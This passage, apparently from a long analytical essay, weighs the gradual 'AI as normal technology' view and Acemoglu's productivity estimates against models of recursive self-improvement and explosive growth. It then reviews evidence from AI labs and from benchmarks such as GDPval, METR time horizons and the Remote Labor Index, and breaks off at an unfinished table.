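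He described the AI of the time as narrow, and quoted the philosopher Luciano Floridi's remark that smart technologies had "the intelligence of an abacus". He also quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said that machine learning was brittle and that each new problem needed its own code, training data and learning structure. This was fair in 2019. A system that played the board game Go could not write a letter, and a company that wanted software for letters had to build another system. General language models have since removed this objection, because one model can draft the letter, summarise the file and write the code that connects the two. They can also do much harder things. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, by working with the company's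 Claude chatbot. The news reached politics within days, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* describes.

Naudé also thought that progress might be about to stall. AI had already been through two "AI winters", periods when funding collapsed, in the 1970s and from the late 1980s until about 2006. He reported signs that another was coming. His evidence was that better results were getting very expensive. By 2018 the largest training runs used 300,000 times as much computation as in 2012. The boom continued despite the rising cost.

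A third reason was that scientists did not understand the human brain well enough to replicate it. As an argument about tasks, this was already weak in 2019, because Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997 without playing chess the way a person does.

His points about employers have held up better. He noted that automation affects tasks more than whole jobs, and that forecasts of job losses depend heavily on their assumptions. One well-known estimate was that machines could take over 47% of American jobs within 10 to 20 years, while another team, using different assumptions, put the figure for rich countries at 9%. He also argued that AI was costly and complex for ordinary firms to adopt. This is less true now, because a small firm can rent a general model and doesn't need a team of data scientists, though it must still work out what to do with the model.

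Upchurch had reached a similar conclusion about robots a year earlier. He used figures from the International Federation of Robotics and reports from individual workplaces to examine the social, technical and economic constraints on their use. Robot sales are a poor guide to today's AI, because a company has to buy, install and maintain a robot but can use software that drafts letters through a web browser. The stronger part of his argument is the distinction between what a machine can do and what employers find worth using, which has since become central to a much more developed case.

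### Why a capable machine can take decades to matter

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, has become the standard statement of this view. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, and they describe superintelligence as usually conceived as incoherent.

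"AI as Normal Technology" divides the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns a method into a product, such as a program that drafts an insurer's decision letters. Adoption is one person's or one firm's decision to use the product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require firms to reorganise and laws and habits to change. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so faster invention doesn't necessarily speed up the rest.

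One limit is safety. The version of the essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, draws on their earlier review of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of the systems used simple statistical techniques that were decades old, because people find it hard to foresee how a more complex model will fail. A tool that Epic sold to hospitals shows why caution is reasonable. It was meant to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which in the test data often meant that a doctor had already spotted the sepsis.

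Organisations impose another limit, which Narayanan compares to the electrification of factories in slides for a World Bank conference. Factory owners who only swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners redesigned buildings and jobs around many small motors. An insurer that gives its claims handlers a chatbot and changes nothing else is in roughly the same position as the early factory owners.

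Surveys that count users can also overstate how fast AI is being adopted. One from August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor gave further examples in a guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. About 12% of doctors in a 2024 survey asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

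These figures show how widely AI had been adopted by 2024 and 2025, but not how fast adoption was growing. A technology used for a few percent of working hours within two years of becoming popular could be spreading slowly or very quickly, depending on what happens next. Electrification also required owners to buy motors and put up new buildings, whereas AI runs on computers that offices already have. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that developers can now offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people at once, and that this has "probably made diffusion slightly faster". But they think diffusion feels much faster than it is because everyone has to keep deciding whether to use each new tool.

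Their most interesting point is that earlier software has already made many of the tasks AI speeds up quick, so the remaining delays come from regulation or other people. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are well known. In law, the gains can cancel out, because if both sides in a lawsuit write twice as many documents, each has twice as many to answer and the client is no better off. This is a reason to doubt that saving time on tasks will always increase output, however good the machines become.

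### From "normal technology" to the missing quadrant

The same argument looked rather different by late 2026. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research organisation and placed its outlook on a chart with two axes: how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capable system and its effects. Many heads of AI companies take only the power seriously, and expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. People who defend existing professions and institutions against AI take only the bottlenecks seriously. Kapoor and his co-authors take both seriously, and say that too few others do.

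They use medicine as an example. An enthusiast predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic replies that clinical trials will still take years. They agree with the sceptic about the trials but think the discussion should go further, since regulators could perhaps make testing faster without making it less safe. In the 2025 essay, they used slow institutions mainly to explain why AI's effects would be gradual, but in 2026 they also treat these institutions as something to reform.

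The largest change concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. The original essay barely mentioned it. The AI as Normal Technology guide explained that Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere near it and that, even if achieved, it would not lead to superintelligence, because the limits on building and using AI lie largely outside the systems themselves. In a footnote, they admitted that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if anyone achieved recursive self-improvement. Fourteen months after the guide, the first item on Kapoor and colleagues' research agenda is measuring progress towards it.

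They still doubt that it is close. Most tests of whether AI can do AI research use tasks whose answers a program can check, and they see a "growing chasm" between performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research and write it up, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. The Riemann hypothesis doesn't settle this because, although the problem was extraordinarily hard, mathematicians can check a proof much more easily than anyone can check whether a research question was worth asking.

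So the later position moves a long way in what it treats as worth investigating and only a little in its account of cause and effect. Narayanan and Kapoor already called AI transformative in 2025, already compared it to electricity, and already expected slow effects even if capabilities advanced rapidly. Kapoor and colleagues keep all of that. (There is a sharper contrast in tone. The 2025 essay held that people could stay in control of AI without "drastic policy interventions", and the 2026 article opens by calling for "dramatic institutional change", but the first is about control and the second about adaptation.)

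Their current view is very close to the weak claim. They describe machines doing more and more intelligent work, with effects that are eventually transformative, at a pace set by people and organisations. They disagree with someone who holds the weak claim mostly about whether to call this a singularity. It is also hard to say what evidence would prove them wrong. In the guide they described the core of their thesis as almost a tautology and "a very weak claim", and wrote that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make readers more sceptical of it. That is consistent, because they never said that capabilities would stall. But it means that only evidence about use and output can test their view, and many years of such evidence might not refute a forecast that effects will take decades.

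### Acemoglu's arithmetic

Acemoglu offers a forecast that is much easier to test. He limits himself to ten years, and Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper he first circulated in 2024, calculates the gain from two quantities: how many tasks AI affects, and how much money it saves on them. He combines them using a version of a theorem named after the economist Charles Hulten:

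*Gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of all costs spent on the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks*

Suppose an economy spends $100 on producing everything, including $5 on writing letters. If AI makes letters 20% cheaper, the same output costs $99. The gain is 5% × 20%, or 1%, and doesn't depend on how impressive the software is or how essential the letters are. This is because competitive firms have already arranged production so that each input costs about what it contributes, and a small saving gives them little reason to rearrange it. A large saving gives them more reason, so this calculation is most accurate when the change is small.

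Acemoglu uses four figures. A study that rated which tasks language models could help with implies that AI could affect 19.9% of the economy's tasks, weighted by their value. A study of computer vision (software that interprets images) suggests that firms could profitably automate 23% of such tasks within ten years. Two experiments, one with customer-support agents and one with people doing professional writing, give an average labour-cost saving of 27%. Finally, labour makes up about 53.5% of the cost of the tasks, so the saving in total costs is smaller than 27%.

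*Tasks affected: 19.9% × 23% ≈ 4.6%*

*Cost saving: 27% × 53.5% ≈ 14.4%*

*Gain over ten years: 4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%*

The total in the first draft was 0.71%, which is easy to misread. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) points out that this is the gain for the whole decade, or about 0.07% a year. The blogger thought a gain of 0.71 percentage points would have been plausible.

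Output should rise by somewhat more than total factor productivity, because firms invest when production gets cheaper. With a capital share of 40%, a 0.66% productivity gain raises output by 0.66 ÷ 0.6, or 1.1%. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI* gives Acemoglu's forecast for GDP as a gain of 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years, so this result is at the low end. American GDP has grown by about 3% a year on average since 1947, so by his figures a decade of AI would add at most about half a year of ordinary growth.

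Acemoglu suspects that even this is too high. The experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn and have a clear measure of success. Later gains would have to come from harder tasks, in which the right decision depends on context and nobody has an objective record of what worked. Adjusting for this reduced the total in his draft from 0.71% to less than 0.55%. In a passage that Fisher and Severini quote, he argues that AI must learn the harder tasks by copying people, and so won't outdo them. His distinction between easy and hard tasks is the best-supported part of his pessimism, and it matches the divide that Kapoor and colleagues found between checkable and open-ended work.

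The estimate of the share of tasks that firms can profitably automate is much easier to challenge. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *The Three AI Pills* (2026) that economists call AI too expensive for some use without realising that the same level of intelligence will soon cost orders of magnitude less. This criticism applies especially well to the 23% figure, which comes from a study of systems that a firm would have to adapt to each visual task separately. The study therefore relies on the assumption about narrow AI that general models have since overturned.

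The survey of working hours that Narayanan and Kapoor cite also casts doubt on Acemoglu's forecast. He expects AI to affect 4.6% of tasks after ten years, but Americans were already using it for between 0.5% and 3.5% of their working hours in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. The two measures aren't identical, and people are unreliable judges of how they spend their time. But if the upper figure is even roughly right, most of the adoption he expected over ten years had happened before his paper appeared in its final form.

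The 27% saving deserves as much scrutiny, because it comes from experiments in which AI helped a person who was still doing the task. That is closer to Nordhaus's change from two pilots to one than to his aircraft with no pilot. Software that did the whole task could save nearly all of the labour cost. The table shows how the result of Acemoglu's formula changes with these figures.

| Assumption | Tasks affected | Cost saving on them | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
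| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu's own figures | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| Firms can profitably use AI on every task it could help with | 19.9% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| AI affects half of all tasks | 50% | 14.4% | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| As in the second row, but AI saves 90% of labour costs | 19.9% | 48% | 9.6% | 0.9% |
| AI affects half of all tasks and saves 90% of labour costs | 50% | 48% | 24% | 2.2% |

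The savings in the last two rows are too large for the theorem to be accurate, so those totals are rough. But if firms used AI on all the tasks that Acemoglu lists as ones it could help with, and it did almost all of the work, productivity growth would rise from 2% a year to nearly 3% for the decade. The method is therefore neutral between the sceptics and their opponents. His small total comes from evidence about early chatbots and the cost of computer vision. Anyone who argues for a larger total has to show that firms will adopt AI that widely within ten years, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

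The formula also omits two of the four ways in which Acemoglu thinks AI could raise productivity, as listed in *contra acemoglu on ai*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It includes automating more tasks and making people better at the tasks they keep, but not improving tasks that machines already do or creating new tasks for people. He left out new tasks because, as he told MIT, nobody yet knows what they will be. But those tasks could still raise productivity. Electricity owed much of its importance to products such as refrigerators and radios, which did not exist when the first power stations opened. A calculation based on cost savings cannot include a new product, because there is no earlier cost to reduce.

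The most serious omission from Acemoglu's estimate is probably faster research. Suppose total factor productivity would grow by 1% a year without AI, and that AI lets scientists and engineers make discoveries 50% faster. Growth then rises to 1.5% a year, which adds about 5% to productivity over ten years, more than seven times Acemoglu's total. He doubts that anyone can forecast such an effect, and ten years may be too short for much of it to reach the economy. But unlike cheaper letters, which raise output once, faster research raises output's growth rate for as long as the research stays fast.

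## The case that gradual automation leads to explosive growth

Some economists think AI would speed up research by a growing amount, because AI can research AI. If the speed-up instead stayed at, say, 50%, technology would improve at a higher but steady rate. If these economists are right, the weak claim is accurate about the present but describes only an early stage. Machines would take over tasks a few at a time and growth would look ordinary for years, until machines did enough of the research for each advance to speed up the next. Economic growth would then become explosive, which by Nordhaus's definition means more than 20% a year. Others set the threshold at 30%, a rate at which the world economy would double in less than three years.

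### How the loop works

Suppose an AI company has its models write and test new training methods. Better methods produce a more capable model from the same chips, and that model does more of the next round of research. A chip company can likewise use AI to design better chips. AI workers also raise output, and part of the extra output buys more chips, which run more AI workers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) calls the research process a technological feedback loop and the reinvestment of output an economic one. Trammell and Korinek, in a review of growth models, distinguish similarly between capital that can "self-improve" and capital that can "self-replicate".

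An ordinary economy has a weak loop of this kind. Higher output lets people save more and buy more machines, but each additional machine adds less than the last because investment does not produce more workers to operate the machines. AI that can do the workers' jobs would remove that limit.

A feedback loop does not guarantee acceleration. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, a model that gets better at general tasks may not get better at the research that is holding development back. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* proposes a test, which is to count how many times output doubles when total research input doubles. If output doubles exactly once, growth continues at a constant rate. Progress accelerates only if output doubles more than once, because then each doubling takes less time than the one before.

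### Kendiukhov's equations

Kendiukhov puts the difference between steady and runaway growth into two short equations. He starts with human engineers of fixed ability *I*, who work on AI at level *A*. With a constant *k*, AI improves at the rate

*dA/dt = kIA*

The engineers stay the same, so *A* grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. Kendiukhov uses processor speed as a rough measure of intelligence and assumes it doubles every 18 months. If people in 2019 were 100 times as intelligent as machines, machines would catch up in about ten years.

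AI then becomes the better engineer, so *A* replaces *I*:

*dA/dt = kA²*

The solution is *A* = 1/(1/*A*₀ − *kt*), where *A*₀ is the level at the changeover and *t* is the time since then. The denominator shrinks to zero at *t* = 1/(*kA*₀), when *A* becomes infinite. With Kendiukhov's figures, this takes 26 months. The first doubling takes 13 months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

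This assumes that doubling an engineer's ability doubles the percentage rate at which AI grows. Other assumptions give very different results, even if AI is doubling every 18 months at the changeover in each case.

| Effect of a more able engineer on AI's growth rate | Equation | Doubling time after the changeover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too small to offset the growing difficulty of the work | *dA/dt = kAⁿ*, with *n* below 1 | Gets longer |
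| Just enough to offset it | *dA/dt = kA* | Stays at 18 months |
| Logarithmic | *dA/dt = kA* ln *A* | Falls to about 7 months after ten years |
| Proportional | *dA/dt = kA²* | Halves each time; *A* is infinite after 26 months |

With logarithmic returns, *A* never becomes infinite in finite time, so there is no singularity in the mathematical sense. But growth still accelerates, and ten years after the changeover AI would be about 28 times as capable as it would have been at a constant growth rate. The weak claim fits the first two rows much better than the third.

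The equations illustrate which factors matter but do not predict a date. Estimates of the brain's computing speed, which Kendiukhov uses to compare people with machines, differ by a factor of more than 100 billion. He calls his own date, around 2030, a lower bound. When he adds random fluctuations to the runaway equation, the explosion comes at widely different times across his simulations, and in some it never comes. Moderate fluctuations can also make runaway growth look exponential for a while, so steady exponential growth is weaker evidence against an explosion than it seems.

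Kendiukhov also shows that the same squared equation can appear if AI and the economy each grow at a rate proportional to the product of the two. In this simple version of the economic loop, runaway growth doesn't require a cleverer engineer.

### How slow would automation have to be?

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, examine the economic loop in more detail. They define explosive growth as 30% a year. Their argument starts from the fact that labour is the one major input an economy cannot increase by investing. If AI could replace workers, an economy could increase labour by investing too.

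Suppose such an economy doubles its AI workers, its machines and its research effort. With existing technology, twice the workers and machines produce twice the output. Doubling the research effort also improves technology by about 25% in the long run, even after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Output therefore rises to about 2.5 times its original level, so the economy can fund the next doubling sooner. Growth would not slow down even if doubling the workers and machines raised output by only 60%, since 1.6 × 1.25 is 2.

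Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument requires no new technology. They estimate that hardware able to match the brain's computing speed costs about $15,000. If software could turn that hardware into the equivalent of an average American worker, an economy that saved 20% of its output could add AI workers fast enough to grow by 30% a year. This calculation is fragile because it leaves out the cost of robots and depends on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. If that speed is ten times higher than they assume, which they consider possible, explosive growth looks unlikely at those hardware prices.

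The most relevant objection to the weak claim is that automation will be slow. Some tasks may need vastly more computing power or data than others, so the gains would arrive over many decades. If output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years at an even pace, it would grow by 12% a year, which would be extraordinary by any past standard but not explosive. Growth would reach 30% a year only if the same rise took 35 years or less.

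Erdil and Besiroglu reply that such a delay requires a very wide gap between the easiest and the hardest tasks. At the widest gap they consider plausible, full automation would take ten billion times as much training computation as the first AI to noticeably affect the economy. They think better hardware and software would close even this gap in 30 to 40 years at the slowest. Recent trends suggest it could happen sooner. The computation needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012, according to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues about their research. If that continued, and hardware prices kept halving every two and a half years as Erdil and Besiroglu report, the gap would close in about 17 years without any increase in spending.

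Computing power is an incomplete measure of how hard a task is to automate, which weakens this reply. A robot that repairs pipes in old houses also needs good hands and experience of such houses, and neither gets cheaper at the same rate as computing. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves call the difficulty of automating physical work a plausible cause of a long delay.

Another argument is that growth would be fast even after a long delay, because the last tasks to be automated are the most valuable. But this holds only if machines eventually automate those tasks and people don't keep adding new ones.

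Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and judge each "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth. But the chance that at least one of them does is higher, so they put the probability of explosive growth this century at about 50%, assuming AI can do nearly every task. Someone who doubts that AI will become that capable can accept this estimate without expecting explosive growth.

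### Why 13% of tasks might be enough

Davidson and colleagues argue that growth can become explosive without AI doing nearly everything. In their model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. If AI takes over the same share of tasks in every sector, including research, they find that growth becomes explosive once that share passes 13%. Automating 8% would double long-run growth.

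A simplified version of the model with rounded figures shows why the number is so low. It assumes that labour receives 60% of national income, and that 1% more research effort eventually improves chips by 5%, software by 1% and other technology by 0.32%. If AI does a share *f* of the tasks in each sector, a 1% rise in the number of AI workers raises research effort by *f*%. Chips then improve by 5*f*% and software by *f*%, so the economy can run about 6*f*% more AI workers. Output rises by about 1.5*f*% once the economy has invested part of the gain, and the higher output pays for more chips.

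| Source of further AI workers, after an initial rise of 1% | AI does 10% of tasks | AI does 20% of tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better chips | 0.50% | 1.00% |
| Better software | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| Higher output, which buys more chips | 0.15% | 0.31% |
| Total | 0.75% | 1.51% |

Each round adds more than the one before if the total is above 1%, and less if it is below 1%, in which case the process dies away. The total plays the same role as Yudkowsky's *k*, and it passes 1% when *f* is about 13%.

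Two thirds of the total comes from better chips, so the threshold depends heavily on chip research remaining as productive as it has been. If 1% more research effort improved chips by only 1%, the threshold would rise to 28%. If chips stopped improving, it would be about 40%. Both thresholds are far below full automation but well above the 4.6% of tasks that Acemoglu expects AI to affect within ten years.

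The software figure matters most in the scenario that worries people at AI companies, in which AI takes over all software research while the rest of the economy changes little. With a return of exactly 1, software research alone is exactly at the threshold. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the true return is probably higher, because AI software has improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If so, AI could become dramatically more capable within months, even with a fixed stock of chips. But Forethought measures research effort by the number of human researchers, who have also had rapidly growing computing power for their experiments. Crediting all the progress to people makes the return look higher than it is.

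In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. They caution that close to the threshold, growth could take many decades to become dramatic. The 13% figure also rests on the assumption that plentiful machine work can make up for slow progress in tasks that only people can do. The researchers consider such bottlenecks important, but find that fast enough automation can overcome them.

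### Fishing, chess and a monkey up a tree

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, so that the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, chips kept improving at their usual pace only because the industry devoted far more labour and capital to research, as the productivity of that research fell by a factor of 18. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not help, because the problems are hard no matter who works on them.

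This is a good reason to distrust Kendiukhov's first equation, in which engineers of fixed ability produce exponential growth indefinitely, because in reality the research effort had to keep growing. But Davidson and colleagues use the same study of chip research, and it supports their case as well as his. If chip performance doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over that period, so an 18-fold increase in effort means each doubling took about 14% more effort than the last. That is roughly where the figure of 5 for chip research comes from. If a doubling in chip performance let twice as many AI researchers work on the next, effort would rise by 100% when it needed to rise by only 14%.

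Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but growth could still accelerate, and he acknowledges that many models of explosive growth already allow for this difficulty. His stronger point is that past returns may not last. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, and many forecasters expect the regular doubling of transistor counts to end this decade if it hasn't ended already.

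Doubling the number of researchers may also less than double their output. The standard models assume that each doubling speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many researchers there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* finds this implausible, because researchers have to divide the work into separate tasks and then combine the results. A million copies of a good researcher cannot all usefully run the same experiment. The author still expects automated research to produce an explosion, but thinks the usual evidence for one is weaker than it looks.

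Thorstad's other main objection is that what computers can do improves much more slowly than their computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power led to roughly linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

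The straight line comes partly from the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, and a straight line on that scale is exponential growth in the odds. The objection also matters less for the economy, because an insurer with twice as many chips can run twice as many claims-handling programs, even if none of them is more intelligent. The objection does much more damage to Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, which requires each machine to be better than the last at designing machines.

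The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised a more basic doubt. He used the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that early success shows a path leads to the goal. *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* illustrates this with a monkey that gets a little nearer the moon by climbing a tree but can never reach it that way. By this argument, automating more tasks is not evidence that AI is on its way to doing everything.

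That is a fair warning against extending the trend in automated tasks all the way to 100%, and Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds of explosive growth apply only if AI gets most of the way there. The objection has less force against Davidson and colleagues, whose threshold is only partial automation. It also doesn't show that any particular path will fail. Someone who raised it when language models could barely hold a conversation would have reasoned correctly but misjudged how far the models would go. The most useful thing to check is whether AI has begun to speed up the research that produces better AI.

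### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to guide or contribute to them. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

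The following month the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say the opposite when he told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the capabilities of Google's models (Mathur 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* gives a fuller account of the interview, in which Kavukcuoglu did not explain how Google uses self-improvement. He also attributed much of the gain to investments and bets the company had made six or seven months earlier, and insisted that there had been no big, sudden change.

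Both statements can be true, because AI can contribute a large share of each year's progress without changing the pace if progress from other sources gets harder at about the same rate. Improving one step of a long process also has a limited effect on the whole. Xataka reports that in 2025 a Google system called AlphaEvolve sped up an important component of Gemini by 23%. If that component took up 5% of training time, training would finish only about 1% sooner.

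The October report is better evidence on acceleration than the November remark because it rests on a measured trend, while the remark came from an executive whose parent company expected to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects that year. Kendiukhov suggests looking for a trend that bends upwards on a logarithmic scale as the sign of runaway growth, and DeepMind did not find one. However, the index comes from one company and covers a short period, and fluctuations could hide the start of a bend.

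In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with less computation than outsiders thought. This makes the software loop more plausible, since researchers can improve algorithms without waiting for new chip factories. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which suggests that a company with unlimited AI researchers would soon run short of chips to test their ideas. His account also doesn't show how much of the algorithmic progress came from AI.

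Nobody has yet measured how much additional research each improvement in AI makes possible, which is the quantity that matters most. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists estimating the conditions for self-sustaining acceleration as future work. The evidence from inside the companies so far suggests a feedback loop that exists but is too weak to change the pace of progress. This is consistent with both the weak claim and an explosion that has not yet reached its threshold.

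Forecasters expect very broad automation to take decades. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records. The panel answered in April and May, months before an AI system helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and might give earlier dates now. Even if the dates are right, explosive growth could start earlier or later. Davidson and colleagues' figures suggest that the loop could become self-sustaining long before AI outperforms good professionals in all these occupations. The near-complete automation that Erdil and Besiroglu describe would also require machines to do the physical work that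 the question excluded.

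## Which intelligent tasks AI performs now

Whether AI performs intelligent tasks, and how fast the range of those tasks is growing, depends on what counts as performing a task. It could mean matching people on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), completing a real assignment to a client's satisfaction, doing so without supervision, or doing so more cheaply than a person. By late 2026, AI matched people on benchmarks across a wide range of office work and completed about two in five freelance projects to the client's standard. There is much less evidence of AI working unsupervised, and whether it is cheaper than a person depends largely on the cost of supervision.

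### Blind comparison with professionals

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy, chosen because most of their work happens on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, each with a written request and a finished product. For 220 of these tasks, which took a professional nearly seven hours on average, other experts in the same occupation compared the professional's product with a model's without being told which was which. They could sometimes guess, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

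In the first results, from 2025, experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of cases. In later results the best model reached about 74%. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI now also uses an internal second version with longer assignments, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points above its predecessor in November 2026. That gain doesn't show how close the model is to a professional.

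Newer models are not always better at this work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the company's adaptation of GDPval. On the usual Elo scale, that means graders would prefer the older model's work about 56% of the time.

A win on GDPval is also weaker evidence of ability than a pass in an exam, because two experts grading the same pair agree only 71% of the time. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to re-examine the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work usable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and roughly 3% were "catastrophic", a category that includes a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 lost about three comparisons in five, so close to 2% of all its work was catastrophic.

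### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty by time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks, ran the models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance that a model succeeds is

*P* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ⁿ)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *n* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If *h* is two hours and *n* is 1, the model finishes 67% of one-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. To succeed 80% of the time, it needs tasks of half an hour or less.

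The horizon describes task difficulty, and models usually take much less time than people on tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

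Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of OpenAI's o3, a leading model in spring 2025, at about 110 minutes, and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. The rise from 110 minutes to 40 hours took about a year and a half, when at the earlier pace it would have taken more than two and a half years.

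The week is much less certain than the 110 minutes. In January 2026 METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the others. Still, human time seems to be a sensible measure of difficulty for software tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a critical reanalysis of 228 of METR's tasks, found that human time predicts fairly well how hard a task is for AI, though the relationship has an odd kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

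METR's main task set consists mostly of programming, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with clear goals that a program can check, so the horizon should not be read as the length of assignment that a manager can hand over. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer with little background knowledge could do in two hours. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI that horizons on real work are far shorter. At 80% reliability, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than people extrapolating METR's chart had expected. Naam uses little if any data from Anthropic, whose models lead on some measures, but internal work is closer to what employers need than a test suite is.

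### Real freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test, using 240 projects in fields including architecture, product design, animation, games and data analysis. Most are jobs that freelancers had already done for pay. The average project had taken the freelancer 29 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less. An AI system gets the client's brief and files, and trained evaluators judge whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

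The best AI system passed 2.5% of projects in October 2025. The record had risen to 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and to 41.3% by 10 November, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3%, about one project more than GPT-6 Astra in third place.

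The rise may be so steep partly because a project fails if any essential part of it fails. Suppose each project has ten essential parts that succeed or fail independently. The table shows the success rate on each part implied by the automation rate.

| Date | Best system | Projects passed | Implied success rate per part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
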